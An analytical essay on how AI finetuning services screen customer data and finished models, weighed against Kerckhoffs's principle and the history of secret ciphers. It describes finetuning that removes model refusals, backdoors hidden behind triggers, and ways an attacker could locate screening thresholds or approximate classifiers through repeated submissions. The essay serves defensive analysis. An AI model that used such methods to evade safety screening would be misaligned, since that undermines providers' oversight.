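# Kerckhoffs's principle and secret screening rules in finetuning services

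## How a finetuning service screens its customers' data

A finetuning service lets customers pay to train a provider's AI model further on their own examples. The provider checks both the examples and the resulting model for harm, and keeps part of the checking secret. Customers know roughly what the rules cover but not exactly what they prohibit. Cryptographers have distrusted this kind of secrecy since the nineteenth century. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, one of the founding rules of cryptography, a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows everything about it except a key, which is a random secret too large to guess that the owner can easily replace. In a finetuning service, the enemy may be a paying customer who can submit repeated jobs and observe the results, and it is not obvious how much of the principle still applies.

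A large language model computes its answers from billions of numbers called weights. The developer sets them by training the model on a vast body of text, then trains it further to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests. Finetuning is another, much smaller round of training. The customer supplies prompts and the replies the model should give, and the training software adjusts the weights in small steps to make those replies more likely. Microsoft's customer manual, *Customize a model with fine-tuning*, includes sample data for a chatbot that is accurate but sarcastic. One line pairs a question about who discovered Antarctica with a reply that names the explorers and adds a jibe about what every school teaches. After training on enough such pairs, a model also answers sarcastically when asked questions that weren't in the file.

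Finetuning services screen customers' data because researchers found in 2023 that finetuning can remove a model's refusals. Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024) recounts that finetuning on ten harmful examples, at a cost of less than $0.20, was enough to make OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo comply with a wide range of harmful requests.

Ten examples is also the smallest job that OpenAI and Microsoft accept, and Microsoft tells customers that so few will not noticeably influence a model's responses. That may be right for teaching a style or a task, but the 2023 researchers concluded that their training had added no new behaviour and had broadly removed the guardrails over behaviour already there. They had never trained the model on the particular harmful tasks they later tested.

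### One job, from upload to use

The customer first prepares a file in which each line holds one example conversation, chooses a base model and uploads the file. OpenAI's guide to its service, *Supervised fine-tuning*, recommends starting with 50 well-made examples. After the upload, Microsoft's service automatically checks the file's format, a step that does not screen for harmful content.

Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, in its November 2025 version, describes two rounds of screening for harm on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. The first checks the customer's data before training. Such a screen relies on a classifier, a program (usually a trained model itself) that reads a text and scores how harmful it is. Microsoft looks for four types of harm: violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm. If it finds any of them above a severity level it has set, the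 job fails and no training takes place.

If the data passes, training takes minutes to hours. Microsoft keeps the cost down with low-rank adaptation, a method that trains a small add-on to the model's weights and leaves the originals unchanged. Fully retraining one table of weights, a matrix $W$ with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, would mean adjusting about 16.8 million numbers. Low-rank adaptation instead learns a correction $BA$, the product of a tall, thin matrix and a short, wide one, and the model then uses $W + BA$. If $B$ has 16 columns and $A$ has 16 rows, together they contain about 131,000 numbers, less than 1% as many. The low cost also matters for the security of the screen, because a customer can afford to submit many jobs.

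The second round of screening tests the finished model, because harmless training data can also make a model less safe. When the 2023 researchers finetuned models on popular, benign datasets, the models lost some of their safety, though less than they did with harmful data. Microsoft simulates a conversation with the new model and scores the replies for the same four types of harm. Its general documentation on safety evaluation suggests how this works. One GPT-4o model generates adversarial prompts, and another rates the answers as very low, low, medium or high risk. Microsoft calls the share of responses with undesired content the defect rate, and if that rate is above the level it considers acceptable, the customer cannot deploy the model. If a customer pauses a job midway, Microsoft also runs the safety evaluation on the partly trained model before providing a deployable version.

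After training, OpenAI similarly assesses the model's behaviour in 13 categories of harm and blocks deployment if too many of the evaluated examples in any category fail.

A harmful job can pass both rounds. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) describes a bad case in which the dataset looks innocuous and the model behaves well under evaluation, but the model has a dangerous capability hidden behind a trigger that only the attacker knows. So providers also monitor the model in use. They can do this because the finished model stays on their servers, and customers send prompts and receive replies without holding the weights. By default, Microsoft applies content filters and blocklists to the OpenAI models it hosts. It also reviews use for patterns of abuse. This review is automated at first, but if the result is too uncertain, authorised employees may read the flagged prompts and replies.

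When a job fails, the customer usually edits the file and submits it again. Even after a job succeeds, the customer may submit another, because OpenAI and Microsoft both accept an already finetuned model as the starting point for another round. Customers therefore go through the screen repeatedly, and the provider gives them a result each time.

### Scores, thresholds and errors

A screening rule is any criterion the provider uses to accept or reject training data or a finetuned model. Under most rules, the provider computes a score and rejects the data or model if the score is above a threshold. Two numbers describe how well such a rule works. The detection rate is the share of harmful jobs it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless jobs it flags.

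Suppose, as an invented example, that a provider receives 1,000 jobs in a month and 20 of them are harmful. The classifier gives each job a score between 0 and 1, and the provider rejects everything above 0.8. This catches 14 of the 20 harmful jobs, a detection rate of 70%. It also rejects 49 of the 980 harmless ones, a false positive rate of 5%. Although that rate is low, 49 of the 63 rejected jobs are harmless, because harmless jobs far outnumber harmful ones.

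If the provider lowers the threshold to 0.5, it catches 18 harmful jobs, or 90%, but also rejects 196 harmless ones, or 20%. Only about one in twelve rejected jobs is then harmful. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, so the provider needs a better classifier to reduce both.

The detection rate also describes a single job, while an attacker may send several. If the detector's errors are independent, then at a detection rate of 70% the chance that at least one of five harmful jobs gets through is $1 - 0.7^5$, or 83%. At a detection rate of 90%, it is 41%. Real errors are not independent, since a classifier that flags a file once will probably flag a near copy of it. Even so, a detection rate that seems high for one job may give little protection against a series of them.

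Providers also cannot count the harmful jobs they missed. They have to estimate the detection rate on test jobs they already know are harmful, and the less those jobs resemble what attackers send, the less reliable the estimate is.

Testing a finished model involves two thresholds. The first decides when a single reply counts as a failure, and the second decides how many failures are too many. If a model gives 200 replies to prompts about violence and 9 of them fail, its failure rate is 4.5%, which passes if the limit is 5% but not if it is 4%. Such small differences can be due to chance. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same model may fail 9 times in one run and 11 in the next. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) tested 150 finetuned checkpoints, or saved versions, from two base models and two datasets. It found that safety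 measurements were inconsistent across changes that should matter little, such as the random seed of the training run. The verdict on a model close to the limit therefore depends partly on chance, and one rejection gives the customer only a rough idea of where the limit is.

### What providers publish and what they withhold

OpenAI and Microsoft disclose similar things about their screening, and both stop at the same point.

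| | OpenAI | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Screening that the documentation describes | Finished model | Training data, then finished model |
| Harm categories | 13, all named | 4, all named |
| Thresholds | One per category, no values given | Same for all customers, no values given |
| What a rejected customer learns | Which categories failed | Which types of harm failed |
| Charge for a job rejected as harmful | Not stated | None |
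| Record of the model test | Results by category, visible in the job | Final verdict only |

OpenAI explains what most of the 13 categories cover. For instance, "illicit" covers advice or instruction on how to commit illicit acts, and "sexual" has an exception for sex education. But it defines four of them (advice, propaganda, sensitive data and highly sensitive data) only as content of that kind "that violates our policies", so a customer whose model fails on "advice" has to guess which advice is prohibited.

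Neither company publishes the test prompts, how many there are, or how the classifier separates a passing reply from a failing one. They also don't publish detection or false positive rates, so an outsider cannot tell whether the screen performs like the first setting in the example above, like the second, or much worse than either.

Customers see somewhat more than Microsoft promises in its documentation. The sample rejection message there lists only the types of harm, but Ayala (2025), in *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, quoted a real one from February 2025 that gave the type, violence, with a count of 70, and had a field for the line numbers of sample offending lines. The message concerned the validation file, which holds the examples a customer sets aside to measure progress, so Microsoft was screening that file as well as the training data. Ayala, who needed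 the violent lines to train a classifier, asked whether an existing permission to change content filters could extend to the training check. According to Microsoft's documentation, customers cannot modify the check's thresholds, and the filter settings they choose for deployed models do not affect those thresholds.

An error message also revealed a moderation test at OpenAI. In May 2026, a user of the company's customer forum complained in a thread title of internal errors in a test called "refusals_v3". OpenAI's guide doesn't mention such a test. The name suggests that OpenAI measures whether a finetuned model still refuses what it should, and that the test is in its third version.

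This feedback is meant to help legitimate customers. OpenAI gives its advice under the heading "How to pass safety checks" and recommends using the failed categories to decide what to retrain. Microsoft ends its messages by asking the customer to fix the data and try again, or to review it and resubmit. Customers with a mislabelled file or an unlucky dataset need this guidance, but the services send the same message to attackers.

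### Who still sells finetuning

The finetuning service that OpenAI's screening documentation describes is in its last weeks. OpenAI launched self-serve finetuning of GPT-3.5 in August 2023, and by its count thousands of organizations have since trained hundreds of thousands of models. On 7 May 2026 it closed the service to organizations that had never used it, and on 2 July to those that had not run a finetuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can create new jobs until 6 January 2027.

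Existing finetuned models keep working only until OpenAI retires their base models. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their "mini" versions shut down on 14 January 2027, along with their finetuned versions. OpenAI's *Deprecations* had already scheduled finetuned versions of GPT-4.1 nano and o4-mini for shutdown on 23 October 2026. The software company Tessl covered OpenAI's email to developers on its blog and gave the reason under a heading saying that frontier models reduce the need for finetuning.

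Microsoft still sells finetuning of OpenAI's models through Foundry, its platform for building AI applications. In February 2026, a Microsoft employee writing as davevoutila (2026) announced in *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* that current customers could keep training both models, and said that hundreds of customers were using finetuned versions. In May 2026, Microsoft's list of trainable models had seven closed models from OpenAI, up to GPT-5. For GPT-5 it offers reinforcement finetuning, in which an automatic grader scores the model's own answers and training favours the answers that score well. Microsoft (2026) moved this offer to "gated" general availability in May, so customers must be admitted before they can use it. In late November, Brady's *What's new in Microsoft Foundry* (2026) still listed training among the areas with new features.

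It is less clear what finetuning services Google and Amazon sell in December 2026, or how they screen customers' data. Stanford HAI's brief of January 2024 named both, along with OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic, as companies that offered finetuning or had announced plans to, but that list is nearly three years old.

A finetuning service can restrict who may train, a defence that does not depend on a hidden rule. An attacker who cannot open an account at OpenAI gains nothing from knowing its screening thresholds. But an admitted customer can turn out to be an attacker, or can lose control of the account to one.

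In the other part of the market, companies sell training on open-weight models, which anyone may download. Microsoft offers four alongside closed models, including Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, runs a training platform called Tinker. Its *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) covers both use through Tinker and downloaded weights, including modified versions. The policy forbids many uses, from mass-casualty weapons to phishing, as well as removing safety measures from the models. It makes the customer contractually responsible for compliance and describes no screening of training data.

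Screening protects less when the customer can download the finetuned model. The provider can refuse a job, but once it has handed over the weights it can no longer filter the model's replies, watch for abuse or switch the model off. The customer can also train the downloaded model again on private hardware, where nobody checks the data. A customer whose job is rejected can often download the same base model elsewhere and run the training without the service. For open-weight models, a secret screening rule therefore mostly keeps harmful training off the provider's own platform. The rule matters more for closed models, because customers can finetune them only through the service. Stanford HAI argued that finetuning interfaces bring the risks of closed models close to those of open ones. Any remaining difference is partly due to screening.

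### What each party wants to know

The provider wants to know which jobs are harmful, but it sees only files and finished models, not the customer's intentions. A dataset of violent messages may come from someone building a tool to block them. When a customer submits a series of jobs, the provider also wants to know whether they are fixing a file or trying to find the screening threshold.

Customers want to know whether their data will pass, preferably before they prepare thousands of examples. If it is rejected, they want to know which lines caused the rejection and how far over the limit those lines were. An attacker, meaning a customer with harmful aims, could use the same information to get harmful data past the screening. Attackers have the same kind of account as other customers and read the same messages, so a full explanation given to all customers also reaches attackers.

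An auditor, an independent party who checks the provider, needs to know whether the provider applied the rule it describes, whether it applied the rule equally to every customer, and how often the rule misses harmful jobs or rejects harmless ones. This requires records, and Microsoft says it keeps only the final verdict on each model. A provider could show an auditor its thresholds and test results in confidence without revealing them to customers.

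## What Kerckhoffs's principle says, and the record behind it

People often quote Kerckhoffs's principle against keeping part of a design secret, as a provider does when it shows its screening thresholds only to an auditor. The original rule is narrower than its common use. It addressed a practical problem in the French army, and Kerckhoffs argued for openness separately, on other grounds.

### A cipher for a whole army

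Auguste Kerckhoffs was a Dutch linguist who taught German in Paris. In *La cryptographie militaire*, printed in a French military journal in January 1883, he complained that hardly anyone in the army below the commanders-in-chief could send a message in cipher. The army used a code dictionary, a book that replaces syllables, words or whole phrases with numbers. A few generals could guard such a book, but French tacticians wanted every regiment and column to correspond secretly, which would put many copies in the field.

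Kerckhoffs set six requirements for a cipher that all the commanders would share indefinitely. The second, now called Kerckhoffs's principle, was that the system must not require secrecy ("Il faut qu'il n'exige pas le secret") and must be able to fall into enemy hands without trouble ("sans inconvénient"). The cipher also had to be unbreakable in practice, if not mathematically. The correspondents had to be able to remember the key without notes and change it at will. The system had to work over the telegraph, be portable enough for one person to operate, and be easy to use.

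Kerckhoffs was referring to secrecy about the physical part of the system, meaning the tables, dictionaries or machines needed to apply it. The key could stay secret. He reasoned that if too many people held the secret equipment, any battle that one of them fought in might give it away, even without a traitor or a brilliant enemy. An Austrian colonel had recently improved the grille, a plate with holes used to scramble the order of letters, and the improvements seemed to him to have made it unbreakable. Kerckhoffs still rejected it for war because it depended on secrecy.

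Some officers thought he was asking for too much. They said that wartime orders matter for only three or four hours and that an army can always change its key. Kerckhoffs replied that a besieged town's message to the relieving army stays sensitive for much longer, and that once the enemy has solved one message, it can immediately read every later one sent with the same key. He called the freedom to change keys essential but deceptive, and said nobody should count on it during a long campaign. Gantmann and Akhawe note in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire* that people often forget the requirement for a replaceable key, although the rule against secret designs depends on it.

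Kerckhoffs also wanted openness for its own sake. He urged the war ministry to give up secret methods and accept only a system that military schools could teach openly, students could describe to anyone, and neighbouring countries could copy. He argued that officers who had studied codebreaking would stop making the blunders that give away the keys of even the best ciphers. He also blamed the shortage of serious work on codebreaking for the army's false confidence. French experts were recommending systems that a moderately experienced codebreaker would solve in under an hour. He told of a dispatch that arrived one Sunday when the head of the ministry's cipher office was away. The minister, who did not have the key, asked his son, a staff officer, to try without it, and the son had the text within hours.

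### From the army to the computer

In 1949, the American mathematician Claude Shannon made the rule an assumption of his mathematical analysis in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems*. He treated a cipher as a family of transformations, one for each key, and assumed that "the enemy knows the system being used". Under this assumption, the enemy knows all the transformations and the probability of each key, but not which key was chosen.

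He expected readers to object that real codebreakers often don't know which system they face, and gave two answers. One was that this ignorance can be counted as part of the key. If an enemy can't tell which of three equally likely types of cipher produced a message, the sender's choice of type acts as $\log_2 3$, or about 1.6, extra bits of key. A simple substitution cipher, which swaps each letter of the alphabet for another, has $26!$ possible keys, about $4 \times 10^{26}$, or 88 bits. Hiding the type therefore adds less than 2% to the length of the key.

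This calculation works only if the enemy can list the candidate designs. Shannon conceded that nobody can put a probability on an entirely new system before discovering it. For such systems he relied on his other answer, that assuming the enemy knows the system is "pessimistic and hence safe, but in the long run realistic", because the designer must expect the enemy to find it out eventually. He did not say how long that takes, which may matter a great deal to a sender whose secrets expire in a week.

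Designers who assume the enemy knows the system also find weaknesses that a large number of keys can hide. Shannon calculated that about 30 letters of intercepted text are normally enough to single out one solution to a simple substitution cipher in English, even though the cipher has an 88-bit key.

Computer security adopted the idea in 1975, when Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* listed eight principles for designing protection, including one called open design. This principle begins "The design should not be secret" and says that protection should depend on keys or passwords, which are easier to guard, and not on attackers' ignorance. The paper gives three reasons: many reviewers can examine an open design without endangering it, sceptical users can satisfy themselves that it is good enough for their purpose, and nobody can realistically keep a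 widely distributed system secret. The text is still in use. For example, *CSE 127* (Levchenko, 2017), a set of slides for a university course on computer security, reproduces the 1975 page.

In a footnote, Saltzer and Schroeder noted that not everyone agreed, especially people used to military security. These critics accepted that protection should not depend on ignorance, but they still wanted to keep the design secret because they thought doing so made an attack harder and gave the defender more chances to catch the attacker in the act.

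### Judging, building and publishing

The footnote distinguishes three things that people often confuse when they quote the principle: judging a system as if the enemy knew its design, building it to stay secure even if the enemy does, and publishing the design.

A provider can evaluate its system honestly even if the system depends on secrecy. Suppose a finetuning provider tests its screen against two groups of attackers. The screen catches 90% of the harmful jobs from people who don't know the rules and 40% of those from people who do. The test follows Shannon's advice and shows that more than half of the screen's protection comes from attackers' ignorance. The provider may accept that, but it should then report a 40% catch rate for attackers who know the rules.

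Building a system that would survive exposure also doesn't oblige anyone to expose it. Petitcolas, who put Kerckhoffs's article online, reads the principle as requiring only that designers treat the method as public while they are creating it. The encyclopedia entry *Kerckhoffs’ Principle* likewise says that everything except the keys "should be considered public knowledge", which is a rule about what designers should assume. A designer can make a system strong enough to withstand an enemy who knows the method, and still keep the method secret. Publishing a weak cipher doesn't make it secure either.

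A designer who believes that a system would survive exposure may be wrong, and most practical systems have no proof of security. The best evidence is usually that capable people have tried to break the system and failed, and publishing the design lets more of them try. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, call this the "many eyes" theory and describe how security researchers have put it into practice. Companies pay rewards for reports of flaws, and NIST, the US standards agency, chooses new cryptographic methods through competitions in which every candidate's design must be public. In one of the paper's examples, outside researchers broke SIKE, a leading candidate for encryption that would resist quantum computers, while it was still being considered, and if its design had been secret, it might have gone into products with the same flaw.

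Hall and colleagues, citing the security writer Bruce Schneier, point out that open code is safer only if people study it and its developers fix the flaws found. They also don't ask for everything to be published immediately. Researchers who find a flaw normally tell the developer privately first, then publish after a delay that leaves time for a repair.

Hall and colleagues also grant that the idea behind secrecy is technically correct. If a team builds the best protection it can and then hides the design, attackers must work out how the system operates before they can look for holes. They object to making secrecy the main protection, which they consider risky at best and a source of false confidence at worst. They add that an attacker can still find the flaw in a hidden system.

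So publishing a design gives up a head start over attackers in exchange for outside scrutiny. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how likely the design is to contain flaws its makers missed and how long it would otherwise stay secret. Four ciphers that their owners kept secret give some evidence on both.

### Skipjack and the Clipper chip

In April 1993, the US government announced an encryption chip for telephones, later known as Clipper, that would keep calls private from everyone except police with a lawful wiretap. The National Security Agency (NSA) had designed the chip's cipher, Skipjack, and classified it as secret. Critics suspected a hidden trapdoor. To reassure them, the government offered to show the design to outside experts. The experts would need a security clearance and could publish their conclusions but not the details. Gomes (1993), in *Critics Belittle Data Security Probe*,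 reported that NIST invited 11 experts and six declined.

The five who accepted met for three days in June and three in July, worked separately in between, and reported on 28 July. Brickell, Denning and colleagues (1993) wrote in *SKIPJACK Review Interim Report* that a full evaluation would have taken many person-years, so they concentrated on how the NSA had designed and tested the cipher. They also ran some tests of their own on an NSA supercomputer, with help from NSA staff. They checked whether Skipjack's output looked random and whether some keys were weaker than others, and tried differential cryptanalysis, a powerful method that compares the cipher's outputs for pairs of slightly different messages.

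The panel concluded that trying every key would not be practical for decades. Skipjack's 80-bit key was 24 bits longer than that of DES, the US standard cipher at the time, and each extra bit doubles the work. If computing costs halved every 18 months, it would take $24 \times 1.5 = 36$ years for breaking Skipjack to cost as much as breaking DES did in 1993. The panel also saw no significant risk that a shortcut would break the cipher. It found that Skipjack's strength did not depend on keeping the algorithm secret, because it had assumed throughout that the attacker knew the algorithm.

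Skipjack is the clearest case of a cipher that was evaluated as if its design were public, built to stay secure if exposed, and kept secret anyway. The government kept it secret to protect the NSA's design techniques and to stop people from building devices that used the strong cipher without the wiretap feature.

Within a year it had failed to do so, although the cipher stayed secret. In *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, Blaze (2011) recalled finding the flaw as a young researcher at AT&T, which made the only full product to use the system. The NSA had given him a card containing a related chip and agreed that he could publish what he learned. Every encrypted session began with a 128-bit block of data that let the police recover the session's key. The receiving chip would not decrypt anything until it received a block that passed its checks. Blaze didn't know the cipher, the secret key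 that protected the block, or the method of checking, so he experimented. The chip rejected blocks in which he had changed a single bit, as well as blocks from earlier sessions.

But the check relied on a 16-bit checksum, a short number computed from the rest of the data. A made-up block therefore passed by luck about once in $2^{16}$, or 65,536, attempts, and Blaze could test such blocks on his own chip. With an accepted block, a device could talk to ordinary Clipper devices and use Skipjack at full strength while giving the police nothing they could use. The secrecy was supposed to prevent this, but Blaze got around it just by submitting inputs and watching which ones the chip accepted.

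The 1993 panel had not cleared this part of the system. NSA staff had briefed it on the police block, but parts of the wider system were still being designed, and the panel left its judgement on them to a later report. Before the panel finished, Jim Bidzos, who ran a rival encryption company, warned that it would see only part of the system and that there were "a million other places" to interfere with messages. In response to Blaze's finding, NIST (1994) maintained that the system had met its basic objective of secure communication with lawful wiretaps. Blaze thinks Clipper would have failed even without the flaw, because it needed costly hardware and a central store of keys that would have attracted thieves.

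The US government declassified Skipjack in 1998, five years after the review. Officially, it did so because industry needed the cipher to build compatible software and smartcards, according to the Department of Defense's *Encryption Formulas Declassified* (1998). Schneier (1998) wrote more bluntly in *The 1998 Crypto Year-in-Review* that the NSA wanted the system in software and could only get that by declassifying it. Saltzer and Schroeder had made the same point in 1975, that a widely distributed system cannot realistically be kept secret.

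Outside cryptographers had their first observations within hours of Skipjack's release on 24 June 1998. Skipjack scrambles a message in 32 rounds, and researchers usually measure a cipher's safety margin by how many rounds they can break. Six days after the release, Biham, Biryukov and colleagues (1998), in *Cryptanalysis of SkipJack-4XOR*, described an attack on a version with all 32 rounds but without four of its XORs, simple operations that combine two strings of bits. They concluded that Skipjack was not a conservative design "with a large margin of safety". The running list in *Observations on the SkipJack Encryption Algorithm* (Biham, Biryukov and colleagues, 1998) shows a stronger result from two days later. Without three of the 320 XORs, an attacker could find the key in about a million steps, which takes a personal computer seconds.

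Biham, Biryukov and Shamir (2005), in *Cryptanalysis of Skipjack Reduced to 31 Rounds Using Impossible Differentials*, broke 31 of the cipher's 32 rounds, but the full cipher remained unbroken. Their attack took about $2^{78}$ steps, still a quarter of the work of trying every key, and needed at least 17 billion messages of the attacker's choosing. They explained why it did not extend directly to all 32 rounds.

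The closed panel was therefore right that there was no practical shortcut. But its report didn't show how close the nearest attacks came, which outsiders established in days. A charitable reading is that the NSA understood the cipher so well that it added no more rounds than necessary. An outsider couldn't have known this in 1993, and a buyer who wanted a wide safety margin would have learned from the report only that the risk was not significant.

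Publication also benefited people who never used Skipjack. To attack it, Biham and colleagues developed a general method that identifies message differences that can never occur and rules out any key that would produce one. They then used the method to improve the best known attacks on two other ciphers.

### Phones, fare cards and police radios

The other three ciphers did worse. They were secret for commercial or regulatory reasons, and nobody invited a panel to report on them publicly the way the US government had for Skipjack.

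The GSM mobile phone standard encrypted calls between the handset and the network with either A5/1 or A5/2, a deliberately weaker cipher for export. Manufacturers received the designs under confidentiality agreements. An expert group at ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, evaluated A5/2 in private and was satisfied with it. An outline of A5/1 leaked in 1994, and in 1999 Marc Briceno, Ian Goldberg and David Wagner reconstructed both ciphers from a phone. Goldberg and Wagner broke A5/2 almost at once. Biryukov, Shamir and Wagner then showed that, after a large one-time computation, a personal computer could recover an A5/1 key within minutes.

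In 2003, Elad Barkan, Biham and Nathan Keller pointed out a more damaging flaw, which was in the handling of keys rather than in the ciphers. A phone used the same key whichever A5 cipher it was running. An attacker could therefore trick a phone into using A5/2, the weak export version, solve for the key, and then decrypt calls protected by a stronger cipher. The industry eventually removed A5/2 from new phones and published the design of A5/1's successor.

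MIFARE Classic is a contactless card from the Dutch chip company NXP that was used to open office doors and pay fares on London's public transport. Its cipher stayed secret for 13 years after the card went on sale in 1994, and apparently no one published an independent review in that time. In December 2007, Karsten Nohl and Henryk Plötz showed how they had photographed the chip's layers under a microscope and read much of the cipher off the circuits. Researchers at Radboud University recovered the cipher by studying how cards and readers communicate. They could then find a key in less than a second after recording one or two exchanges with a reader. NXP sued to stop them from publishing and lost in July 2008. The judge held that any damage would come from selling a flawed chip, not from describing it.

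The longest-kept secret was the design of the four original encryption ciphers in TETRA, a 1995 ETSI standard for radios used by police forces, ambulance services and some infrastructure operators in many countries. Only companies that signed a confidentiality agreement could see the ciphers. In 2023, the Dutch security firm Midnight Blue extracted them from a radio and published its findings. One cipher, TEA1, officially used an 80-bit key, the same length as Skipjack's, but a step unknown to outsiders cut the key to 32 bits. An ordinary computer can try all of the roughly 4.3 billion 32-bit keys in about a minute. This makes the search $2^{48}$, or roughly 280 trillion, times easier than the official length suggested. The firm also found a flaw in how radios and base stations agree on the time, which exposed traffic encrypted with any of the four ciphers. Within months, ETSI decided to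 publish them.

Some of the people involved in the closed review of TEA1 must have known about its weakness, because ETSI had specified TETRA's security together with national security agencies and attributed the strength of the encryption to export rules. Buyers did not know, and a water company or small police force could reasonably have assumed that an 80-bit key gave 80 bits of security. Much the same is true of A5/2. Outside scrutiny helps here because insiders who find a flaw, or put it there, may not want to tell the people it harms, a reason the many-eyes theory leaves out.

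Clipper, GSM and TETRA also had serious flaws outside the cipher, in Clipper's short checksum, GSM's reuse of a key and TETRA's clock. MIFARE Classic's random numbers were easy to predict too. Reviewers tend to concentrate on the secret component because people argue about it, but their approval of it is little evidence that the rest of the system is secure.

### Secret designs that held up

Defenders of secrecy can point to successes. Nobody has published a practical attack on full Skipjack that beats searching for the key. Midnight Blue found no weakness in TEA2, the cipher reserved for European police and emergency services, although it too had been secret for decades. Open designs also fail, as SIKE did. The sample is also skewed, because secret ciphers become known when someone extracts them from a mass-market device or their owner releases them. The comparison therefore leaves out the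 ciphers that governments still keep secret, which may be very good.

This reply is fair, but it supports less than its defenders usually want. Skipjack was strong because of how the NSA designed and tested it. The 1993 panel learned that dozens of NSA evaluators had tried to break the design, many of them for at least a year, and that the designers had revised it repeatedly in response. They even removed features that allowed no attack but resembled ones that might. The NSA could do without outside scrutiny because it had a large staff of codebreakers. An organisation without such a staff must rely on outside critics or have none. The sample may also be skewed in the other direction, because a secret cipher that a foreign agency had quietly broken would look to outsiders like one that had held up.

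The record does show that secrecy delays the discovery of flaws by outsiders. About ten years passed between the design of the GSM ciphers and their full publication. The gap was 13 years for MIFARE Classic and 28 for TETRA. Outside researchers would surely have found the shrinking key in TEA1 much sooner if ETSI had published the cipher in 1995. But users could not tell whether they were safe during those years, and when the secrets came out, they had phones, cards and radios that were expensive to replace.

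Together, the four cases strongly support judging a system as if the enemy knew it and building it to survive exposure. Their support for publishing the system depends more on circumstances. It is strongest where the designer has few people in-house trying to break the system, or where the designer's interests differ from those of the people who rely on it. Both may be true of a company that screens finetuning data, which is one reason outside review matters there.

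Researchers recovered the ciphers of GSM, MIFARE Classic and TETRA from equipment that anyone could buy and study. A finetuning provider has an advantage here because its screening software stays on its own servers, where customers cannot take it apart. Customers can still submit inputs and see which are accepted, as Blaze did with his card. But his chip checked tens of thousands of attempts automatically and at no charge, while a finetuning job may take hours and the provider can see who submitted it.

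## Which hidden parts of a screening system behave like a key

Kerckhoffs allowed an army one secret, the key. A finetuning provider keeps several, including its thresholds, its classifiers and the prompts it uses to test finished models. Most of these lack the properties that make a key safe to rely on, so the provider can't satisfy Kerckhoffs's principle by calling them keys. The choice of which jobs to inspect closely comes nearest to having those properties.

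### What earns a key its place

In Petitcolas's summary of the principle, security must lie in the choice of key. A good key can carry that burden because it has five properties:

1. The owner draws it at random, so nobody can work it out from public facts or from the owner's habits.
2. It has too many possible values for an attacker to try them all.
3. It is unrelated to the design. Knowing how the system works doesn't help an attacker find the key, and a stolen key reveals nothing about the system.
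4. The owner can replace it at little cost.
5. An attacker learns almost nothing from a wrong guess, except that it was wrong.

The last property matters because a large number of possible settings doesn't protect a lock that reveals which parts of a guess are right. A combination lock with ten dials has ten billion settings, but if each dial clicks when it reaches the right digit, a thief can solve the dials one at a time and needs at most 100 tries.

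Cryptographers measure the size of a secret by its entropy, the attacker's uncertainty about it in bits. If the possible values have probabilities $p_1, p_2, \dots$, the entropy is $H = -\sum p_i \log_2 p_i$. For $N$ equally likely values this equals $\log_2 N$, so a fair coin toss has one bit. A random 128-bit key has $2^{128}$ possible values, or about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$. At a trillion guesses per second, trying them all would take about $10^{19}$ years.

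If an attacker knows that a threshold lies somewhere on a scale of 100 steps, and every step is equally likely, its entropy is $\log_2 100$, or about 6.6 bits. In practice it is lower, because very strict and very lax thresholds are unusable. If only ten of the steps give tolerable error rates, about 3.3 bits remain. Wrong guesses also reveal more about a threshold than about a 128-bit key, where each one rules out only one of about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$ values. If the service rejects a file that scores 60, the threshold must be below 60, which rules out two-fifths of the scale, and a handful of such answers can locate it.

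### Six hidden parts

The table applies the five properties to what a provider might hide.

| Hidden part | Random | Too many values to guess | Unrelated to the design | Cheap to replace | Little to learn from wrong guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of harm categories | No | No | No | No | No |
| Threshold | No | No | Partly | Partly | No |
| Phrase list | No | Only as a whole | No | Partly | No |
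| Classifier's weights | Partly | Yes, but a similar classifier may do | No | No | No |
| Test prompts | If sampled | Yes, but similar prompts may do | No | Mostly | Mostly |
| Choice of jobs for deep inspection | Yes | Not for a single job | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The harm categories are part of the design. OpenAI and Microsoft publish theirs, and hiding them would achieve little, since an attacker who wants instructions for violence doesn't need a list to know that the provider objects. If the categories leak, the provider also can't replace "violence" with something else, as it could a leaked key.

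A threshold is easier to replace, because an engineer can change it in a moment. But the provider can move it only within the narrow range that keeps error rates tolerable.

OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) includes blocklists among the company's guardrails, along with hash-matching, which compares files with digital fingerprints of known material. A list of blocked phrases is like the lock with clicking dials. There are a vast number of possible 500-phrase lists, but each phrase triggers a rejection separately, so an attacker can learn about one without knowing the other 499. If the list leaks, the provider can easily add phrases but can't safely drop the old ones, because they are still signs of harm.

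The classifier's weights and the test prompts are harder to place.

Nobody will guess the weights of even a small classifier, since 100 million weights stored at 16 bits each take up 1.6 billion bits. But an attacker needs only a fair idea of how the classifier will score one particular file, and another classifier trained on similar examples of harm may provide it. The two will often agree because both approximate the same public notion of harm. Oliynyk et al., who survey the theft of machine learning models, also note that outsiders can approximate a model's behaviour just from its outputs on inputs they submit.

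An attacker with a substitute classifier could not be sure how closely it matched the real screen. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected*, a customer described running a dataset through the company's public moderation classifier, which approved almost all of it. The finetuning service then rejected the same dataset as unsafe. The customer asked whether the hidden check was stricter, or whether it added up the risk across the whole file. OpenAI's guide describes only a test of the finished model, so the thread is also evidence that the company screens training files.

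Hiding the weights therefore gives some protection. The amount depends on the gap between the real classifier and the best substitute, not on the 1.6 billion bits, and that gap may shrink as public classifiers improve. If the weights leak, retraining takes time and money, and a new classifier trained on the same examples will probably make many of the same mistakes.

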